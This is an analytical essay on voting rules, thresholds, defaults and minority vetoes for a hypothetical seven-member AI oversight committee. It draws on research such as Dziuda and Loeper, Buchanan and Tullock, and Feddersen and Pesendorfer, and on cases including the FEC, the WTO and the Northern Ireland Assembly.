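Members may also vote against a change they want now because it would become the default for later votes. *Dynamic Collective Choice with Endogenous Status Quo* (Dziuda and Loeper, 2011) models two voters who repeatedly choose between the same two policies, left and right. Events shift both voters' preferences, so each sometimes prefers left and sometimes right, but one always leans further right than the other. The policy changes only if both agree, and each period's policy becomes the default for the next.

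The default matters to these voters only when they disagree, since they can change it whenever they agree. When they disagree, the left-leaning and right-leaning voters always want their own side's policy. Each therefore tries to keep that policy in place, even in periods when they would prefer the other one. This makes disagreements more common, which makes the default more valuable and so gives both voters more reason to hold out.

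In one of Dziuda and Loeper's numerical examples, the voters' preferences differ 34% of the time but their votes differ 77% of the time. If the voters are far enough apart and care enough about the future, they never agree on anything. The published version, Dziuda and Loeper (2016), adds that even voters with almost identical preferences can end up in this complete gridlock if they are patient enough.

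The same thing could happen on the committee if every change of policy needs five votes. Suppose a released model has a flaw that engineers can fix in a month. The sceptics think that suspending the model for that month would save 100 lives on balance, but that suspending it for the rest of the year would cause a net loss of 800. Restoring the model afterwards would require at least one concerned member's vote. The sceptics will support the suspension only if they put the chance that restoration will be blocked below one in nine. Otherwise, the flawed model stays in use although all seven members would prefer to suspend it for a month.

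Under simple majority rule this problem disappears, because the middle member can reverse any decision and so has no reason to fear making one. Dziuda and Loeper also found that making a policy harder to adopt can keep it in place more of the time. In their example with three voters, the left policy is in place 69% of the time under majority rule. They then require all three votes to move to the left policy but only two to move away from it. If voters ignored the future, this change would lower the left policy's share to 55%. Because voters look ahead, its share rises to 99.96%. The middle voter, who leans left, almost never agrees to leave the left policy because either colleague could block a return to it.

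A committee that makes release harder to approve than withdrawal could see a similarly unexpected result, because moderate members might refuse to withdraw a model if they fear they could never release it again. The example depends on a middle voter who leans towards the disfavoured policy, and on a decision that members can reverse. It is therefore a reason to be careful with such rules for models on a company's servers, but not an argument against a high threshold for publishing weights, which cannot be undone.

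The committee may be able to get around this problem by choosing a measure that nobody will want to keep. *Gridlock and Inefficient Policy Instruments* (2018) extends the model and finds that adding an inefficient option can leave every policymaker better off. Inefficient measures are easier to repeal, so opponents risk less by accepting them. For example, the committee might agree to have staff check each customer by hand, at great expense, even though it could not agree on a cheap automatic filter that might stay in place for years.

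*Deadlock on the Board* (Donaldson, Malenko and Piacentino, 2020) describes a different kind of deadlock, which can occur even under majority rule. In the model, a company's directors vote at two dates on whether to replace the current policy with a single alternative. Every director values a policy's quality, but each also gets a private bonus from policies of a favoured type. The alternatives change over time, so a director's favourite may not be available until the second date. The board is "diverse", meaning that no majority shares a favourite. The seven-member committee, with two camps of three, would be diverse in this sense.

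At the second date, a diverse board picks the better policy because only a minority of directors has a personal stake in either option. But at the first date, directors can see that a good policy will be hard to replace later. If their own favourite might be proposed at the second date, they would rather keep a weak policy that it could replace. They can therefore all reject an alternative that they all think is better than the current one.

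Suppose the committee uses a mediocre outside evaluator to test its models, and all seven members agree that another firm would be better. The concerned members hope that a stricter firm will be available next year, and the sceptics hope for a more lenient one. Neither camp wants to hire the better firm now, because the other camp would then see no reason to replace it next year.

This deadlock occurs when pb ≥ 1/δ + ½(v₀ + v₁), where b is the private bonus, p is the chance that the next alternative is a given director's favourite type, and δ is the weight directors put on the second date. The quality of the current policy is v₀ and that of the better alternative is v₁, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With seven directors, p can be at most one in seven. If the two policies score 0.2 and 0.6 and directors weight the two dates equally, the bonus must be at least 9.8, nearly ten times the value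 of the best possible policy. If they give the second date five times as much weight, a bonus of 4.2 is enough. Deadlock in this model therefore requires strongly partisan directors, which is more plausible on a body where some members believe that millions of lives depend on their side winning.

The paper's real-world evidence is suggestive. It cites a survey in which 67% of directors reported being unable to decide some issues, and 30% had seen a dispute that threatened the company's survival. It also describes Uber's 2017 search for a chief executive. Press reports suggested that Travis Kalanick, the former chief executive and still a director, preferred a weak candidate who would be easier to displace. That fits the theory, but an ordinary power struggle could also explain it.

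The two models suggest different remedies. Dziuda and Loeper's voters want to lock in their own side's policy, so changing the default changes how they vote. Donaldson and colleagues' directors want whichever policy will be easiest to replace, and the result does not depend on the default. Shorter terms help in this second model because directors who will soon leave care less about future votes. The preference for easily replaced policies can also lead a board to replace a good policy with a worse one, and a higher voting threshold would make that harder.

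### Expiry dates and brinkmanship

An expiry date can keep a decision from becoming the default when members later fail to agree. In the example of the flawed model, the sceptics refused a suspension because they might not be able to end it. If every suspension lapses after a month unless five members renew it, they can vote for one safely. Chicago Policy Review's *How Fear of the Future Causes Political Gridlock* (2017) likewise argues that legislators might respond more readily to economic shocks if they could credibly commit to short-term measures.

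Dziuda and Loeper support expiry dates for this reason. In their model, voters have no reason to vote strategically if the default is fixed in advance, so they follow their current preferences. They prove that a well-chosen set of fixed defaults always gives voters at least as much combined welfare as defaults that are not fixed in advance, though the best default may have to vary with circumstances, such as whether the economy is in recession. Their real-world examples include British income tax, which lapses unless Parliament renews it each year, and laws in 24 US states that close public agencies unless legislators act.

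The expiry should be automatic, because if members have to agree on a date each time, they have one more thing to fight over. Members may also disagree about what should happen on expiry, since each camp would like its own policy to be the permanent default. An expiry date also can't reverse the release of model weights that the company has already published.

The main objection to expiry dates is that they invite brinkmanship. As the deadline approaches, the members who mind the default least can refuse to renew until the others give way. Suppose the company's permission to offer a model lapses every 1 July and renewal requires five votes. The sceptics think the model saves 900 lives a year on balance, so they would accept burdensome conditions to keep it. The concerned members are happy to see it withdrawn, so they can insist on the conditions they want before voting to renew.

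Much of US federal spending falls to zero if Congress does not renew it. After the 43-day government shutdown of late 2025, it is hard to agree with Dziuda and Loeper, who cited this in 2011 as a fixed default that works well.

A milder default weakens the threat, as it did in Oregon. But Oregon's safety net tied each year's default to the previous year's spending, the link that causes gridlock in Dziuda and Loeper's model. A committee can avoid both problems by choosing a moderate default that stays fixed. For example, when permission expires, a set group of vetted testers could keep access regardless of what the committee decided the year before. Holding the renewal vote two months early would also give members time to try again before anyone loses access.

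An oversight body can also lower the threshold if a deadlock persists. Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, once required the US to find another 12.5% of the votes for important decisions, according to Forethought. After 60 days the requirement fell to 8.5%, which the US could reach without any European support. Lowering the threshold guarantees an eventual decision, but the side that benefits has little reason to compromise in the meantime.

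### The Federal Election Commission

The US Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, has the even division that many people would want on an AI oversight body. It has six seats, and no party may hold more than three. Policymaking and enforcement require four commissioners to agree (Garrett 2023, *Federal Election Commission*). When the commission splits three to three over whether to investigate a complaint, it does not investigate. This default favours the accused and any commissioner who wants less enforcement.

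The FEC's deliberations often end in partisan deadlock, according to *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026). An overall deadlock rate would be misleading because it would include many routine matters, such as late reports, on which commissioners usually agree. Deadlocks are concentrated in disputed cases, where a decision would do most to clarify the law.

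Former commissioners disagree about what causes the stalemates at the Federal Election Commission. In The New York Times' *The Senate confirmed three people to the Federal Election Commission*, the Republican Caroline Hunter attributed them to the bipartisan structure. The Democrat Ellen Weintraub and another Republican, Trevor Potter, blamed some Republicans' lack of interest in applying the law to either party. If Weintraub and Potter are right, better negotiation would not help much, because a tie already prevents enforcement and commissioners who prefer that outcome have no reason to concede anything.

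After a tie, the commission usually closes the case, and the complainant can sue. The courts then look to the reasons of the commissioners who voted against going ahead, even though they were only half of those voting. But closing a case also takes four votes, and without them it formally stays open. From about 2021, Democratic commissioners sometimes used this rule to favour enforcement by withholding their votes to close, which let complainants sue the commission for failing to act. If the commission loses such a suit and still does nothing, the complainant can take the alleged offender to court directly.

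Since spring 2025 the commission has lacked the quorum it needs to vote, so it cannot even reach a tie. President Trump had dismissed Weintraub, and Republican resignations left three members on 30 April, one short of a quorum. Another Republican left in October, according to the LobbyComply Blog, leaving two Democrats. NOTUS's *Trump Put the FEC on Ice; Its Return Remains an Open Question* (2026) reported that the remaining commissioners could not open investigations, issue fines, write rules or hold public meetings. By December 2026 more than 300 enforcement cases had accumulated, and Greenwood reported that about a third were approaching the five-year time limit for civil penalties. Delay is likely to spare the accused in those cases from civil penalties permanently.

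The Senate was due to vote on 7 December 2026 on two Republican nominees, whose confirmation would restore the quorum. Shana Broussard, who chairs the commission, had called for this in her *Statement on One Year Without Quorum* (2026): "Optimally, the Commission should have six commissioners, but we'll take four." With only four commissioners, however, a four-vote requirement would let any one of them block a case. The seven-member committee would face the same problem if it required five votes and had two vacancies. With a third vacancy, it could pass nothing, and the default would apply to every question.

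### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

Changing the default can greatly alter how a consensus rule works, as it did at the World Trade Organization (WTO). Under the trade agreement that preceded the WTO, a panel's ruling in a dispute took effect only if no member government objected, so a government that lost could block the ruling against it. Under the WTO's Dispute Settlement Understanding, in force since 1995, a ruling takes effect unless every member present agrees to reject it, a rule known as reverse consensus. Adoption is practically automatic because rejecting a ruling would require the winning side to vote against its own victory.

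An oversight body could treat an independent evaluator's findings in the same way, letting each finding stand unless all seven members reject it. One member who is worried about AI risk could then uphold a finding that a model is unsafe, and one member who doubts the risk could uphold a finding that it is safe. Reverse consensus therefore moves most of the power from the members to whoever writes the findings, so each camp will care a great deal about who the evaluator is.

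The WTO did not extend this protection to appointments. Its appeals court, the Appellate Body, had seven seats and needed three members to hear a case. Governments filled those seats by ordinary consensus, so any one government could block an appointment. The US, which accused the court of exceeding its powers, began blocking all new appointments in 2017. By December 2019 only one member remained, and that member's term ended in November 2020.

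Without enough judges, the appeals court could not finish any appeals, and a panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending. A government that lost before a panel could therefore stop the ruling indefinitely by appealing, which gave losing governments back the power to block even though the reverse-consensus rule was still in force.

The WTO has majority voting rules, which Forethought lists as a simple majority for ordinary matters, two thirds for admitting members and three quarters for interpreting or waiving obligations. But the Dispute Settlement Understanding requires consensus for decisions about the dispute system unless it provides otherwise. Letting judges stay until their successors arrived would have been a simple safeguard. FEC commissioners can stay on when their terms expire, but this does not help when they resign or a president dismisses them.

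### Emergency powers

Sometimes doing nothing becomes more dangerous while a body deliberates. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the limits on training stay the same if no decision passes. But as algorithms improve, developers can build increasingly capable models without exceeding the computing limits. The treaty's Executive Council would begin with two members, the US and China. A majority would require both, so either country could prevent an ordinary vote from tightening the limits.

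The draft therefore gives its director-general an emergency power to change some limits at once where inaction would be dangerous. This power also needs a default for when the council doesn't reach a decision. If an emergency change lasts until the council overturns it, the director-general needs the support of only one of the two countries to keep it in force. If the change lapses unless the council confirms it, either country can end it by opposing it. A short expiry date limits the damage from a bad decision, but an opponent of the change could then wait for it to expire.

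On the seven-member committee, a safety officer, rather than any two members, could have the power to order a temporary suspension. The committee would have good reason to let the officer impose restrictions but not lift them, since a mistaken release might be permanent.

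## Supermajority requirements

A supermajority requirement means that a proposal passes only if it wins a set share of votes greater than one half. Oversight bodies adopt one mainly to stop a narrow majority from acting alone.

On a small body, many different thresholds require the same number of votes. With seven members, 60%, two thirds and 70% all require five votes, while 75% (which some engineering committees use), 80% and 85% all require six. Small differences in wording can still matter when a seat is empty. Two thirds of six members is four votes, but 67% of six is 4.02, so a 67% rule requires five.

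### Independent members and voting blocs

If each of the seven members votes yes half the time, independently of the others, the 128 possible patterns of votes are equally likely. At least four members vote yes in 64 of them, at least five in 29, at least six in eight, and all seven in one. Each extra vote required beyond four cuts the chance of passing by more than half.

The arithmetic changes when members vote in camps. The middle column below treats the concerned camp, the sceptical camp and the seventh member as three blocs, each voting yes half the time. The last column covers the harder case where the two camps always take opposite sides.

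| Votes required | Seven independent members | Three independent blocs | Camps on opposite sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 25% | 0% |
| 6 | 6% | 25% | 0% |
| 7 | 0.8% | 12.5% | 0% |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six makes no difference to the blocs, because each bloc already has a veto at five. Requiring all seven votes also gives the seventh member a veto.

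Raising the threshold from four votes to five matters much more, and it also leaves the seventh member unable to change the result. That member and one camp are now a vote short, while the two camps together have six votes and need nobody else. If a body appointed a moderate to cast the deciding vote between its camps, raising the threshold by one vote would take away that role.

In practice, members don't always vote with their camp. Suppose the sceptics make a proposal, each concerned member has a 10% chance of supporting it, and the seventh member has a 50% chance. The proposal passes 64% of the time if it needs four votes, 15% if it needs five and 1.5% if it needs six. The choice between five and six matters only if members sometimes vote against their camp, but in this example requiring the sixth vote makes the proposal about ten times less likely to pass.

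### Harm to the outvoted and the cost of deciding

The classic argument for supermajorities comes from the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), they consider a person who must choose a voting rule for a whole class of future decisions. This person expects some harm from decisions that others will make against their wishes. The more members who have to agree, the less of this harm the person should expect. Under unanimity they should expect none, because they can veto anything that would hurt them.

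Agreement also takes time and effort, and these costs rise with the number of votes required, steeply so near unanimity. When every vote is essential, each member can profit by holding out, whereas at a low threshold the others can ignore a member who demands too much and find the vote elsewhere. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs, and there is no general reason why that should be a simple majority. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of the same book, adds that someone who cared only about the cost of deciding would choose dictatorship.

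Buchanan and Tullock conclude that different decisions need different rules. If a decision could seriously harm a person, that person will want a rule close to unanimity. Their example is a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes the permitted use of a piece of land.

A unanimity rule protects only members who can accept the default outcome, meaning what happens if the body does not act. If stopping a release takes all seven votes, one sceptic can let it go ahead and expose the concerned members to the risk they fear. Buchanan and Tullock weigh the costs of leaving matters to private action, but only as a reason for or against collective decisions in general.

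In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae proposed, and Michael Taylor proved, a theorem that supports simple majority over supermajority rules. If members vote independently, each is as likely to favour a proposal as to oppose it, and losing is equally bad on either side, then simple majority gives every member the best chance of getting the result they voted for.

If the members of a seven-member committee vote independently and are each equally likely to vote yes or no, a four-vote requirement makes a member's vote decisive 31% of the time, when exactly three of the other six vote yes. In the other 69% of cases, the member's vote does not affect the result but matches it half the time. The member therefore gets their way 66% of the time. This falls to 62% if five votes are required, 55% for six and 51% for seven.

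Defenders of supermajorities can reject the assumption that an unwanted release and an unwanted refusal are equally bad. If a member thinks the release is more than 1.33 times as bad as the refusal, the best threshold under the same calculation rises from four votes to five. It rises to six votes above a ratio of 2.5, and to unanimity above a ratio of 6.

The two camps disagree about the ratio, so their dispute about risk becomes a dispute about the threshold. Concerned members think a bad release could cause a net 49,000 deaths, far more than they would expect from a mistaken refusal, so their ratio supports requiring unanimity. Sceptics who see little harm in any release would put the ratio near or below one and choose a simple majority. A committee is more likely to settle the dispute before it has a particular model to consider, when neither side knows what it will want to release or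 stop.

### Voting cycles and the 64% rule

A supermajority requirement can also stop a committee's votes from cycling among the same options. Suppose the committee can hold a model back, offer access through the company's servers or publish the weights. The concerned members prefer these options in that order. The sceptics prefer server access, then publication, then holding back. The seventh member distrusts any arrangement that leaves the company in sole control, and would publish the weights or, failing that, hold the model back.

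Under simple majority rule, holding back beats the servers by four to three, the servers beat publication by six to one, and publication beats holding back by four to three. Whatever the committee chooses, a majority would rather have something else. If a change needs five votes, only the move from publication to the servers still passes, so the cycle disappears.

Requiring five votes prevents any cycle among three options on this seven-member committee. A member with consistent preferences can support at most two of the three steps in such a cycle, so the members can supply at most 14 votes, and the cycle would need 15. With four options, they can supply up to 21 votes, one more than a five-vote cycle needs, so preventing every cycle requires a threshold of six.

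Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, show that under two restrictions on voters' preferences, a 64% requirement eliminates cycles in large electorates, however many options there are. If preferences can take any form, cycles are possible under every rule short of unanimity.

One restriction is on individual preferences. In a simple version, each voter has an ideal policy and prefers whichever option is closer to it. If policies differ on several dimensions, a flat boundary separates the voters who prefer one option from those who prefer the other. The other restriction is on how voters' ideal policies are spread. Roughly speaking, they must become less common with distance from a shared centre, rather than cluster at opposite ends.

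Under both restrictions, the share of voters who prefer any given alternative to the average of all the ideal policies is at most 1 − (d/(d+1))^d, where d is the number of dimensions. This limit is 50% for one dimension, 56% for two and 58% for three. It approaches 63.2% as the number of dimensions grows, so no proposal can win 64% of the vote against the average.

An oversight body split into two camps doesn't meet the theorem's restriction on how opinions are spread, so the theorem is no reason for it to choose 64%. The vote-counting argument is a better guide because it requires no assumption about what members want. It also shows that stability can entrench the status quo. In the example, no option can win five votes against either holding back or the servers, so whichever is already in place will stay there.

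### Decisions that cannot be undone

The case for a supermajority is strongest when an option cannot be undone and the committee votes on it repeatedly. In the earlier example of monthly votes on publishing a model's weights, the seventh member had a 20% chance of joining the sceptics at any meeting. Suppose each concerned member also has a 2% chance of joining them at any meeting, and that these chances are independent. Over a year, the probability of publication is 97% if it requires four votes, 14% if it requires five and 0.3% if it requires six.

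These figures are probably too optimistic, because a higher threshold gives much less protection against errors that members share. For example, one persuasive but mistaken safety report could convince several members at the same meeting.

The political scientist Anthony McGann argues that majority rule protects minorities better than supermajority rules do. In his view, a minority is protected mainly by its ability to join with others and overturn a decision that hurts it. Raising the threshold adds to the policies that no available coalition can overturn, so the worst policy a member could be stuck with may get worse and never gets better.

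This is a serious objection to high thresholds for ordinary policy. If the committee has approved a weak filter on a model that runs on the company's servers, the three concerned members and the seventh member could replace it under simple majority rule, but not if a change requires five votes. But the argument fails for published weights, because no coalition can recall them. McGann's reasoning also fits a member who does not know which side the default will favour better than it fits a concerned member whose committee holds models back by default, since that member knows the default favours their side.

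The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg objects that supermajority rules treat members unequally. When release needs five of seven votes, three opponents outweigh four supporters, so the rule gives more weight to some members' judgement than to others'. Schwartzberg would rather keep majority decisions and add procedures, such as delays, that make members reconsider. One reply is that all seven members have the same vote whichever side they take, so the rule favours an option instead of a person. That reply is convincing when members move between sides, but less so when the camps are fixed, because everyone then knows in advance whose votes will count for more.

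A delay guards against one member's passing doubt, but it helps much less when a narrow majority is firmly convinced and wrong. Requiring a supermajority is worth some loss of equality when the committee is deciding whether to publish model weights, but usually not when it could reverse the decision the next month.

### Why unanimity can produce more mistakes

Requiring all seven votes to approve a release may not be the safest rule, even if requiring one more vote makes a dangerous release less likely. In *Convicting the Innocent*, Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998) challenged the similar intuition that requiring unanimous verdicts protects innocent defendants. In their model, a unanimity rule can make a jury likely both to convict the innocent and to acquit the guilty, and the probability of convicting an innocent defendant may rise with the size of the jury.

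Unanimity can lead jurors to vote strategically. Under this rule, a juror's vote matters only when everyone else has voted to convict. A juror with private doubts can reason that, in this case, the others must have seen strong evidence of guilt, and may vote to convict despite those doubts. If several jurors reason this way, they can convict an innocent person even though each had grounds for hesitation.

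The effect can be large on a committee of seven. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, and each member privately sees a test result that is right 70% of the time. Members vote without talking to each other, and all of them want to release a model if it is more likely safe than dangerous. If release requires four votes and everyone votes according to their own test result, the committee releases 13% of dangerous models and holds back 13% of safe ones.

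If release requires all seven votes and each member votes according to their own test result, the committee releases only 0.02% of dangerous models. But members who understand the rule will not vote that way. In equilibrium, where no member gains by changing how they vote, a member with an alarming result votes for release about 70% of the time. The committee then releases 19% of dangerous models and holds back 48% of safe ones, both worse than under simple majority.

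If members are more cautious and vote to release a model only when they are at least 90% sure it is safe, unanimity lets through 0.5% of dangerous models, compared with 2.9% under a five-vote rule. But it also holds back 84% of safe models, compared with 35%. A 90% standard implies that a wrong release is nine times as bad as a wrong refusal, and at that ratio the five-vote rule still does better overall. Unanimity does better only if a wrong release is much more than nine times as bad.

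Laboratory evidence supports part of the theory. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) put people in groups of three or six and gave them a problem like a jury's. Under unanimity, a large fraction voted strategically, choosing the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, much as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted. Yet the groups still made fewer wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, which the theory did not predict.

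Discussion weakens the problem further, because members can tell each other what they know instead of inferring it from a hypothetical vote. Goeree and Yariv (2011), in *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, compared simple majority, two thirds and unanimity in groups whose interests ranged from shared to conflicting. The rules produced significantly different outcomes when members could not talk, but discussion reduced the differences and helped groups make better use of their information under every rule.

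The division of an AI oversight body into camps also weakens the strategic effect. A concerned member who expects the sceptics to vote yes regardless of the evidence learns nothing from their yes votes, and so has less reason to set aside an alarming result. But the same distrust makes discussion less useful.

*When Consensus Acquits*, a working paper from the London School of Economics, gives a different reason to doubt unanimous decisions. If somebody may have captured a court, a unanimous verdict could be a sign that the judges are no longer independent, and some dissent makes a conviction more credible. The paper's historical example is the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Judaea, which by tradition acquitted a defendant whom every judge voted to convict. In standard models, more votes to convict always mean stronger evidence of guilt, because the models assume that judges form their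 views independently.

By the Sanhedrin's reasoning, a seven-to-nothing vote to approve a release would deserve less trust than a six-to-one vote if the company may have influence over every member. Copying the rule itself would be a mistake, because a captured committee could evade it by arranging for one member to vote no. But a unanimous vote is weak evidence of safety when all seven members relied on the same company report.

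### Higher thresholds and longer deliberation

The theories so far mostly treat members' information as fixed, but committees can keep gathering it, and the voting rule affects when they stop. *Deliberating Collective Decisions* (Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2018) models a group that can keep deliberating before it decides. In the model, rules closer to unanimity lead to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, as do more patient members and more diverse preferences.

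They also find that majority rule is more vulnerable to impatient members. *Does Majority Rule Produce Hasty Decisions?* (Chan and Suen, 2012), an earlier paper that became part of this work, explains how a single impatient member can rush everyone. Suppose a seven-member body is split into two camps of three, and the seventh member wants to go home and will support whichever camp moves to a vote first. Each camp then has a reason to move before the other does, so both stop asking for further tests, even if some of their members would have liked to see the results. A five-vote rule removes this danger because a camp and one impatient ally have only four votes, which is too few to end the discussion.

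Chan and Suen find that under a supermajority rule, one extremely patient member cannot make the group deliberate forever. On the committee, five or six others can go ahead without that person, whereas under unanimity they would have to wait.

Longer deliberation helps only while there is something to learn. By the committee's figures, each month's delay to a safe model results in 83 more deaths, and once the tests are finished, waiting another month does not improve accuracy. Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues found that the members of balanced committees all prefer letting a moderate chair control the deliberation to a rule such as unanimity. The seventh member is the obvious candidate for chair, and letting them decide when to vote would restore some of the influence that a five-vote threshold takes away.

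### Thresholds that rise with the stakes

An oversight body can set different thresholds for different decisions. International organisations commonly require more votes for decisions with larger or longer-lasting effects. In Forethought's survey, the strictest rules usually cover money, security or changes to an organisation's founding rules. The International Monetary Fund requires 70% of votes for investment decisions and 85% for amendments. The World Health Organization requires two thirds to pass its budget or appoint its director-general. The Council of the EU decides many questions by a qualified majority but requires unanimity on tax and security.

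That pattern shows which rules governments will accept, but not whether those rules produce good decisions. Forethought notes that many of them seem to have come out of particular negotiations. Members who can leave or refuse to join often insist on a high threshold for the things they care about most.

Cardano, a blockchain network, is a newer example that somewhat resembles the seven-member committee. According to *Cardano's Voltaire Governance* (Talmon and Elem, 2026), token holders govern the network by electronic vote and control a treasury worth about $235 million in July 2026. The paper describes seven types of proposal, and the required majority varies by type. A constitutional committee checks whether certain proposals comply with the network's constitution, and more than 67% of its members must approve them.

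The first such committee had seven seats. Four belonged to organisations that had built or supported the network, and the community elected the other three. A simple majority would have let the four appointed members decide every case. The 67% rule required five votes, so the three elected members could block any proposal they all opposed.

An AI oversight body could require more votes for decisions it cannot reverse. Four votes could be enough to offer a model through the company's servers or to withdraw it. Keeping those two thresholds equal avoids the problem Dziuda and Loeper identified, in which moderates refuse to withdraw something because they fear they could never restore it. Publishing the model's weights, which it could not undo, could take five votes, though a committee whose members often break ranks might prefer six.

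Reversibility is a better basis for the tiers than expected harm because the camps can agree on what is reversible even when their estimates of the danger differ widely.

With tiers, members can also disagree about which tier a decision belongs in. The sceptics might claim that giving the weights to 200 "trusted partners" is a limited release and needs only four votes, although one leak would make it permanent. If a simple majority settles such questions, four members can publish the weights by first voting that publication belongs in the lower tier. The definitions therefore need to rely on facts that are easy to check, such as whether a copy of the weights leaves the company's control. Cardano enforces some of its limits automatically, with software that checks a proposal's figures. Few questions about AI models are that simple, but a written definition is still harder for members to interpret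 to suit themselves than a word like "major".

### The rule for changing the rule

A supermajority requirement does little to constrain a body that can amend it by simple majority. Suppose publishing a model's weights takes five votes and only four members, a simple majority, are in favour. The four can lower the requirement to four votes, then publish the weights in a second vote. The requirement still constrains members who would be embarrassed to change the rules for one decision, but embarrassment is unlikely to stop a camp that believes lives are at stake.

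A simple majority can get around a supermajority requirement written into the rules if it can decide how those rules are interpreted, as happened in the US Senate. In 2013 ending debate on a nomination took 60 of 100 votes, and ending debate on a change to the rules took two thirds of those voting. The Democratic majority did not amend the text. Its leader claimed that a simple majority was enough to end debate on most nominations, the presiding officer rejected the claim, and senators overruled the presiding officer by 52 votes to 48. In 2017 a Republican majority used the same method to extend the change to Supreme Court nominees, again by 52 to 48.

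In a 2004 paper, the economists Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson worked out when a voting rule will survive its own amendment procedure. In their model, a constitution requires s votes for ordinary decisions and S votes to change s. It is self-stable if there is no other value of s that at least S members prefer. They proved that a self-stable combination always exists, but that a constitution using the same number for both may not be self-stable.

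On a seven-member committee that holds models back by default, the three concerned members want s, the number of votes needed to release a model, to be as high as possible because they expect to oppose most releases. The three sceptics want it low, and the seventh member prefers four because their own vote then decides. If s is five and S, the number of votes needed to change s, is four, the sceptics and the seventh member will lower s, so the constitution is not self-stable. If both are five, the constitution is self-stable because neither those four members nor the three concerned members have enough votes to change s.

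Setting both numbers at four is also self-stable, as long as the seventh member's preference doesn't change. If that member comes to distrust their own judgement and wants a fifth vote as protection, there will be four votes to abolish simple majority, which is enough. Those four members could even lock in a six-vote rule, as in the earlier example of a sudden takeover.

A body can prevent this by requiring as many votes to adopt a threshold as the threshold would require. A six-vote rule would then need six votes to pass, so the camp that proposed it would have to win over all three opponents, or two of them and the seventh member. The amendment rule should also apply to itself; otherwise, four members could lower S and then s. S should be at least as high as the highest threshold it protects.

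Delaware law automatically protects some supermajority requirements from repeal by a smaller vote. If a company's certificate of incorporation requires more directors' votes than the statute does, only that larger vote can change the requirement. A requirement that appears only in the bylaws lacks this protection. If the certificate lets directors amend the bylaws, a simple majority of them can usually remove the requirement, unless the bylaws demand a larger vote. On the Cardano network, the elected representatives and operators vote on changes to the constitutional committee's threshold, rather than the committee itself.

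When a threshold is hard to change, mistakes in it are hard to correct. A committee might require five votes to publish a model's weights, then find that most of its cases involve small, harmless models that three members refuse to exempt. A fixed review date is safer than an expiry date, because four members who preferred a simple majority could get one by waiting for the threshold to expire. With a review date, the committee would have to debate the threshold every two years, say, and the existing rule would stay in force unless five members agreed on a replacement.

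## Vetoes and other powers for a minority

A high voting threshold gives a veto to any minority large enough to keep a proposal from reaching it. An oversight body can also give a minority separate powers to block or delay a decision, or to force a question, an inquiry or a published answer. Some of these powers hinder the majority much more than others.

Suppose four members of the seven-member committee want to release a model and the three concerned members object. If any three members can block a release, the model stays off the market for as long as they object. On the committee's figures, a year's delay would lose 1,000 lives if the model is safe. If they can only postpone the vote by a month, the delay would lose at most 83, and they have that month to change one colleague's mind. If they can only make the company publish a written answer to their concerns, the release may not be delayed,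 but the other four can read the answer and still vote for release.

A power to delay needs a limit on how many times it can be used. If each of the three could postpone the vote once, they could hold the model back for three months, and 250 people would die because of the delay. A power to force a question can also become a power to delay if the vote has to wait until the members who asked are satisfied. But if the vote goes ahead on a fixed date, a company that wants the release has a strong incentive to answer late. One solution is to hold the vote once the company has answered, whether or not those members are satisfied.

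### Concurrent majorities

Under a concurrent majority rule, a proposal passes only if each of two or more groups approves it separately. The American politician John C. Calhoun made the classic case for this rule in the 1840s, when he wanted the slaveholding South to have a veto over the national majority. Company law also uses such rules. In Delaware, for example, if a change to a company's certificate of incorporation would harm the rights of one class of shares, the holders of that class get a separate vote.

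If the committee requires a majority of all seven members and also a majority of each camp, it can pass a proposal that a five-vote rule would reject, or reject one that a five-vote rule would pass.

| Concerned members in favour | Sceptical members in favour | Seventh member | Five votes required | Concurrent majorities required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | In favour | Passes | Fails |
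| 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Against | Fails | Passes |
| 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | Against | Passes | Passes |

If all seven voted independently and each said yes half the time, a proposal would pass 25% of the time under concurrent majorities and 23% under the five-vote rule. The two rules are about equally strict, but concurrent majorities favor proposals with support spread across the camps. Under concurrent majorities, two members of the same camp can block a proposal that the other five support. The seventh member's vote never affects the result, because two votes from each camp make a majority of seven.

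### Who belongs to which camp

Shareholders belong to a class because of the shares they own, but members of an AI oversight body would be grouped by their opinions, which evidence ought to change. Suppose a set of tests convinces one of the three concerned members that the risk from most models is below the break-even point. If that member stays in the concerned camp, someone who agrees with the sceptics casts a third of the camp's votes. If the member leaves, a majority of the camp requires both remaining members, so either can block a proposal alone. The camp's veto would then be easier to use because one member had moved towards the sceptics.

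Somebody also has to decide which camp each member belongs to. If members choose for themselves, they can choose tactically. Two sceptics who registered as concerned would expand that camp from three members to five, three of whom could approve a release. The sceptics would then need to win over only one of the three genuinely concerned members instead of two. If the company or a trust assigns the labels, it can fill the concerned seats with people who are only mildly worried. The body could instead classify members by their past votes, but this would give them a reason to vote with their classification in mind.

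Something similar happened in the Northern Ireland Assembly, whose members designate themselves as unionist, nationalist or other. In November 2001 three members of the Alliance Party, which belongs to neither community, redesignated themselves as unionists to give David Trimble the unionist majority he needed to return as first minister. A 2006 law stopped members from changing designation during a term unless they changed party. Freezing designations makes sense when they reflect a lasting political identity, but it would be odd to freeze a member's estimate of risk.

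A simpler method is to give the power to any three members. Both the concerned camp and the sceptics can then use it, and nobody has to register.

### The petition of concern

Northern Ireland also provides one of the best-documented examples of a minority veto. The 1998 Good Friday Agreement, which largely ended three decades of violence, created an assembly in which unionists, who want to stay in the United Kingdom, share power with nationalists, who want a united Ireland. Under the original rules, any 30 members could sign a petition of concern about any matter due for a vote, which then needed cross-community support. According to agendaNi's *Unionists veto EU observer status motion*, this means majorities of both the unionists and the nationalists voting, or 60% of everyone voting, including at least 40% of each group.

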